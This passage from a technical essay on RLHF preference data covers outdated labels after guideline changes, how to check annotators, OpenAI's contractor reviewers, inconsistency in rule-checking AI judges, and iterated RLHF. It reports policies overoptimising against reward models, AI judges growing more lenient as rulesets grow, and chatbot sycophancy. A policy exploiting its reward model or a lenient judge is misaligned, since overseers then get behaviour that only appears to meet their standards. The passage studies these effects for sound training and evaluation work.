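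Held-out comparisons from the same pool would hide the problem, as they hide any error that most labels share. On these pairs, a reward model that always followed the old rule would be 82% accurate, and one that always followed the new rule would be 18% accurate. Cleaning methods and noise-correcting losses would tend to favor the old rule for the same reason.

The 18% figure assumes that the reward model can't distinguish old pairs from new ones. The answers in the newer pairs will often come from a newer version of the policy, so a reward model might learn to apply the old rule to answers in the old style and the new rule to the rest. That would reduce the problem as long as the policy's answers resembled those in the newer pairs.

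### Adding, reweighting or relabelling

If a share $n$ of the labels on these pairs follows the new rule, the newly correct answer wins $0.1+0.8n$ of those labels. It wins half only when there are as many new labels as old ones.

| Remedy | New judgements | Share favoring the newly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18% |
| Add 8,000 new labels | 8,000 | 50% |
| Add 62,000 new labels | 62,000 | 80% |
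| Count each new label 63 times | 0 | 80% |
| Drop the 9,000 old labels | 0 | 90% |
| Relabel the 9,000 old pairs | 9,000 | 90% |

Relabelling the old pairs costs about as much as adding enough new labels to produce a tie. Dropping the old labels reaches the same 90% at no extra cost, but leaves 1,000 labels instead of 10,000. That may be enough for a simple ban on claimed experiences, but is less likely to be enough for a rule that depends on context, such as when to answer a medical question directly.

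Reweighting adds no labeling cost but wastes information. If each new label has a weight of 63, all 10,000 labels, old and new, estimate an average no more precisely than about 1,300 equally weighted labels would. Giving that weight to every label in the new batch would also waste information in the rest of the dataset. If another 90,000 pairs were unaffected by the rule and had the same mix of old and new labels, they would provide only as much information as about 11,700 equally weighted labels. The weights should therefore apply only to the affected pairs, but a developer who can identify those pairs can drop or relabel them instead.

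Reversing the old labels would also make 90% of them right without any new judgements, provided that the rule reverses every pair. If 3,000 of the 9,000 pairs did not involve a claimed experience, reversal would make about 2,700 correct labels wrong.

Relabelling depends on finding the affected pairs. A language model could search for them, and it wouldn't have to find them all. If it missed a random tenth of the old pairs, relabelling the others would still bring the share favoring the newly correct answer to 83%. Systematic misses do more harm. For example, a search that overlooked every pair in Portuguese would leave the old rule in force for Portuguese speakers.

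### Revising a guideline

Most published accounts of guideline revision come from projects that label text rather than compare answers, but the procedure carries over.

1. Have several annotators judge the same sample of pairs, and collect the pairs on which they split. It helps to know their reasons. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) ask annotators for a sentence or two to justify each ranking.
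2. Work out whether the cause is an unclear rule, careless work or a real difference in preferences.
3. Rewrite the rule around the cases that caused trouble. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that infers traits of speakers from what they say, needed a ruling on statements such as "I was vegetarian 10 years ago". The team wrote its rulings on recurring cases into a shared document, and a senior expert settled the remaining discrepancies.
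4. Retrain the annotators and test them on the same items. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), whose annotators judge how two policy directives are related, used 90 training pairs with both annotators' original labels, the correct label and written reasons. A blind test on 30 other pairs measured agreement before and after training. It compared annotators with the correct labels as well as with each other, which matters because two people can share a misreading.
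5. Relabel the examples that the revision affects. After three changes to the guideline for *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset about the results of clinical trials, the team revised 500 abstracts to match and labelled another 140 under the new version.
6. Store the guideline version, the date and an annotator code with every label. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from research on prion diseases, lists how its rules changed: "brain" became an anatomical location, for instance, and "death" a complication. The team did not compare the two annotators' training labels because it had not kept them as separate versions.

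These projects did not measure how much a reward model gains from a revised guideline. A controlled test would randomly give half of the annotators the old guideline and half the new one, and have both groups label the same pairs. Researchers would then train a reward model on each set of labels and compare the resulting policies under the new guideline. No published experiment appears to have done this for preference data. The closest result may be in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where notes that included a guideline for each pair made human labels somewhat more useful, but those notes did not replace an earlier guideline.

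Measuring agreement before and after training is weaker evidence, because annotators may improve with practice whatever the guide contains. With only 30 test pairs, a rise in agreement from 21 pairs to 24 (70% to 80%) could also easily be chance.

### Telling carelessness from disagreement

When annotators disagree because a rule is unclear, a developer who blames carelessness may dismiss good annotators and leave the rule unchanged. Showing annotators some pairs a second time and measuring agreement again after clarifying the rule help to separate the two causes.

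| Cause | Same annotator, same pair again | Agreement after a clearer rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Usually the same choice | Rises | Relabel the affected pairs |
| Careless work | Often a different choice | Changes little | Monitor, change the pay or replace the annotator |
| Different preferences | Usually the same choice | Changes little | Keep the conflicting labels |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how many checks a company needs on its annotators' work. In their model, an annotator judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the others. The usual check is to have an expert judge the same pairs. They argue that this works poorly for preferences because a careful annotator can legitimately disagree with the expert. They propose measuring how consistent each annotator's own judgments are.

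Testing whether annotators repeat their own choices could take fewer checks than comparing them with an expert. In a hypothetical example, a careful annotator always makes the same choice when shown a pair again, and agrees with the expert on 75% of pairs. If the annotator starts to pick at random on a fifth of the pairs, agreement with the expert falls from 75% to 70%, while self-consistency falls from 100% to 82%. For the drop to be twice the typical sampling error, the company would need about 340 expert judgements to measure agreement, or about 18 repeated pairs to measure self-consistency.

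Real annotators waver on near ties and may remember their earlier choice, so the repeated pairs should have a clear winner and be shown again days later. Checking self-consistency also doesn't catch annotators who reliably follow a bad rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would get a perfect score, so a company still needs some pairs with answers it can verify.

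#### Paying for careful work

Careful work takes effort from annotators, and the company can't observe that effort directly. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of pay under these conditions. A binary contract pays one of two amounts, for example by adding a fixed bonus if an annotator's monitored score passes a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the average score.

Both leave the company worse off than if it could see quality directly. With $n$ checked pairs, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

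$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{(binary)}, \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{(linear)}$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information from one check. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the shortfall a hundredfold under linear pay but only about fourteenfold under binary pay, and Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the linear rate. One likely reason is that an annotator who is safely above the threshold gains almost nothing from extra care. Earlier work had favored binary contracts, but it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort.

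These are rates of improvement, so they don't establish which contract is better when a company checks only a few pairs. The formulas also imply that doubling the information in each check is worth about as much as doubling the number of checks, so the choice of monitoring method affects pay as well as quality control.

When a guideline changes, the answer key has to change too. In the recipe example, annotators who followed the new rule 90% of the time would match the old key on only 10% of the affected pairs. They would lose their bonus for doing what the company had asked, and would soon go back to the old rule.

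### OpenAI's reviewers

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible replies. Internal documents that Cox saw show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

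One reviewer said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which relays 404 Media's reporting. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef", much like the new rule in the recipe example. The project pays over $50 an hour, so low pay doesn't obviously explain the complaint. This is only one person's account, but if it is typical, careful reviewers could disagree because they followed different versions of the guidelines or different halves of a contradiction. Their work might then be marked as poor when it is checked against an expert's.

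Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese summary of the same reporting, gives the rating scale as 1 to 7. Such ratings need extra care when guidelines change. Suppose one reviewer gives the friendly recipe answer a 6 under the old rule, and another gives the plainer one a 5 under the new rule. A preference pair built from these ratings would teach the old rule, even though the second reviewer would have given the friendly answer a 3. Developers can avoid this by comparing only ratings made under the same guidelines. OpenAI does not seem to have made public how it treats ratings from earlier versions of its guidelines.

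#### Contractors who use AI

A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. An internal document bars the people who check contractors' work from using AI, including translation tools and Grammarly, a writing assistant. It also rules out AI detectors as unreliable. The checkers look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

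Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few people like this would do limited harm. If 4% of labels were random, 1% were deliberately wrong and 10% of the rest were ordinary mistakes, the overall error rate would be 12.5%. That would reduce the effective sample size by about 12%.

Labels from chatbots are more worrying because their errors don't cancel out. Contractors who consult the same chatbot all add its preferences to the data, perhaps including the sycophancy that OpenAI hired them to reduce. These labels would also pass a self-consistency test if the chatbot gave the same verdict twice. Cox spoke to only a few anonymous contractors and gives no rate of AI use, so the size of the problem is unknown. One internal document mentions more than ten thousand contractors across OpenAI's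 projects.

### Changing a rule without relabelling

In 2024 OpenAI described a method called Rule-Based Rewards, which lets developers change some behavior without collecting new human comparisons. Developers write short statements about a response, for example that it refuses in a judgmental tone. A language model estimates whether each statement is true of the response, and training adds a weighted sum of these estimates to an ordinary reward model's score. To change the desired behavior, developers edit the statements or their weights. In more recent rubric-based rewards, an AI judge similarly checks a response against a list of criteria, which may apply to many prompts or just one.

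Outdated labels still affect the policy if the ordinary reward model was trained on them. In the recipe example, that model scores the friendly answer about 1.5 points higher than the plainer one. If claiming a personal experience carried a penalty of 1 point, the friendly answer would still lead by 0.5, and the policy would keep learning the old behavior, though more slowly. A penalty of 3 points would put the plainer answer ahead by 1.5. The developer has to set the penalty high enough to outweigh the effect of the old labels, or remove those labels from the reward model's training data.

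Adding a rule can also change how an AI judge applies the existing ones. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared judgements on single rules with judgements on whole rulesets. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this response against a rule on regulated advice alone, but not when it checked the response against OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

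When judges applied a rule inconsistently, they were almost always more lenient if it came as part of a larger set. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Adding a twentieth rule may therefore weaken the other nineteen, even if their wording stays the same. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

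Judging each rule separately would avoid the inconsistency, but a ruleset with 100 rules would need 100 judgements per response. The separate judgements could also be wrong, since a judge looking for a single kind of violation may find it too often. Liao and colleagues measured consistency, which doesn't establish which of two conflicting judgements is correct. After changing a ruleset, a developer would need to retest the judge on human-labelled examples for every rule, including the unchanged ones.

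### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Revising the guidelines changes how annotators judge old answers but adds no new answers to the dataset. Because optimization moves the policy towards answers absent from its reward model's training data, developers also collect on-policy data. They sample pairs of answers from the latest policy, have people compare the answers in each pair, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat.

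Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, but too much else changed between batches to isolate the benefit of comparing fresh answers.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the cycle under more controlled conditions. It ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that supplied all the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and the study repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

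Overoptimization shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. The reward model's and gold model's average scores moved closer together, but their score distributions still separated at high divergence, so the averages did not reflect some of the remaining errors.

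Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Some of that advantage comes from size, because by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the latest batch. But a reward model trained only on the latest batch also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number of comparisons. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons help for reasons other than quantity.

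Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds did little better than using the newest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooling the data.

#### Where to restart the policy

The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. The most robust choice was to restart from the original policy every time, as Bai and colleagues had done for their assistant. This discards the previous round's policy training but keeps what the reward model has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their answers had become less varied, which left little for further training to select from, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

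One compromise was to start each round from weights partway between those at the start and end of the previous round. Policies trained this way improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward model, but the method could not correct the runs that had gone most wrong. Restarting from the original policy each round also has a drawback, because the policy can move only as far from the original as one round of training takes it. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the compromise could catch up with restarting given more rounds.

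The models were very small and a gold model supplied the labels, so three rounds is not a reliable stopping point for a commercial system with human annotators.

#### Pooling after a rule change

The advice to pool every round depends on the labelling standard staying fixed. The same gold model labelled every batch, so a comparison from the first round was still correct in the fourth. If the developer had changed a rule after the third round, pooling would have recreated the recipe example, with three batches labelled under the old rule and one under the new. If annotators followed their rule 90% of the time, the newly correct answer would win only 30% of the affected comparisons. Pooling is still sensible for pairs that the rule doesn't affect, but a developer can separate these out only by knowing which guideline applied to each label.

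Fresh comparisons alone may teach a new rule slowly. Suppose the policy still claims a personal experience in 95% of its recipe answers. Only 9.5% of pairs sampled from it will contain one answer that makes such a claim and one that doesn't, so 9,000 fresh pairs would provide about 855 that bear directly on the rule. The 9,000 old pairs all contain this contrast. To get it in fresh pairs, a developer could instruct the policy to follow the new rule in one of the two answers. Those answers would be slightly less typical of the policy, but every comparison would then test the rule.
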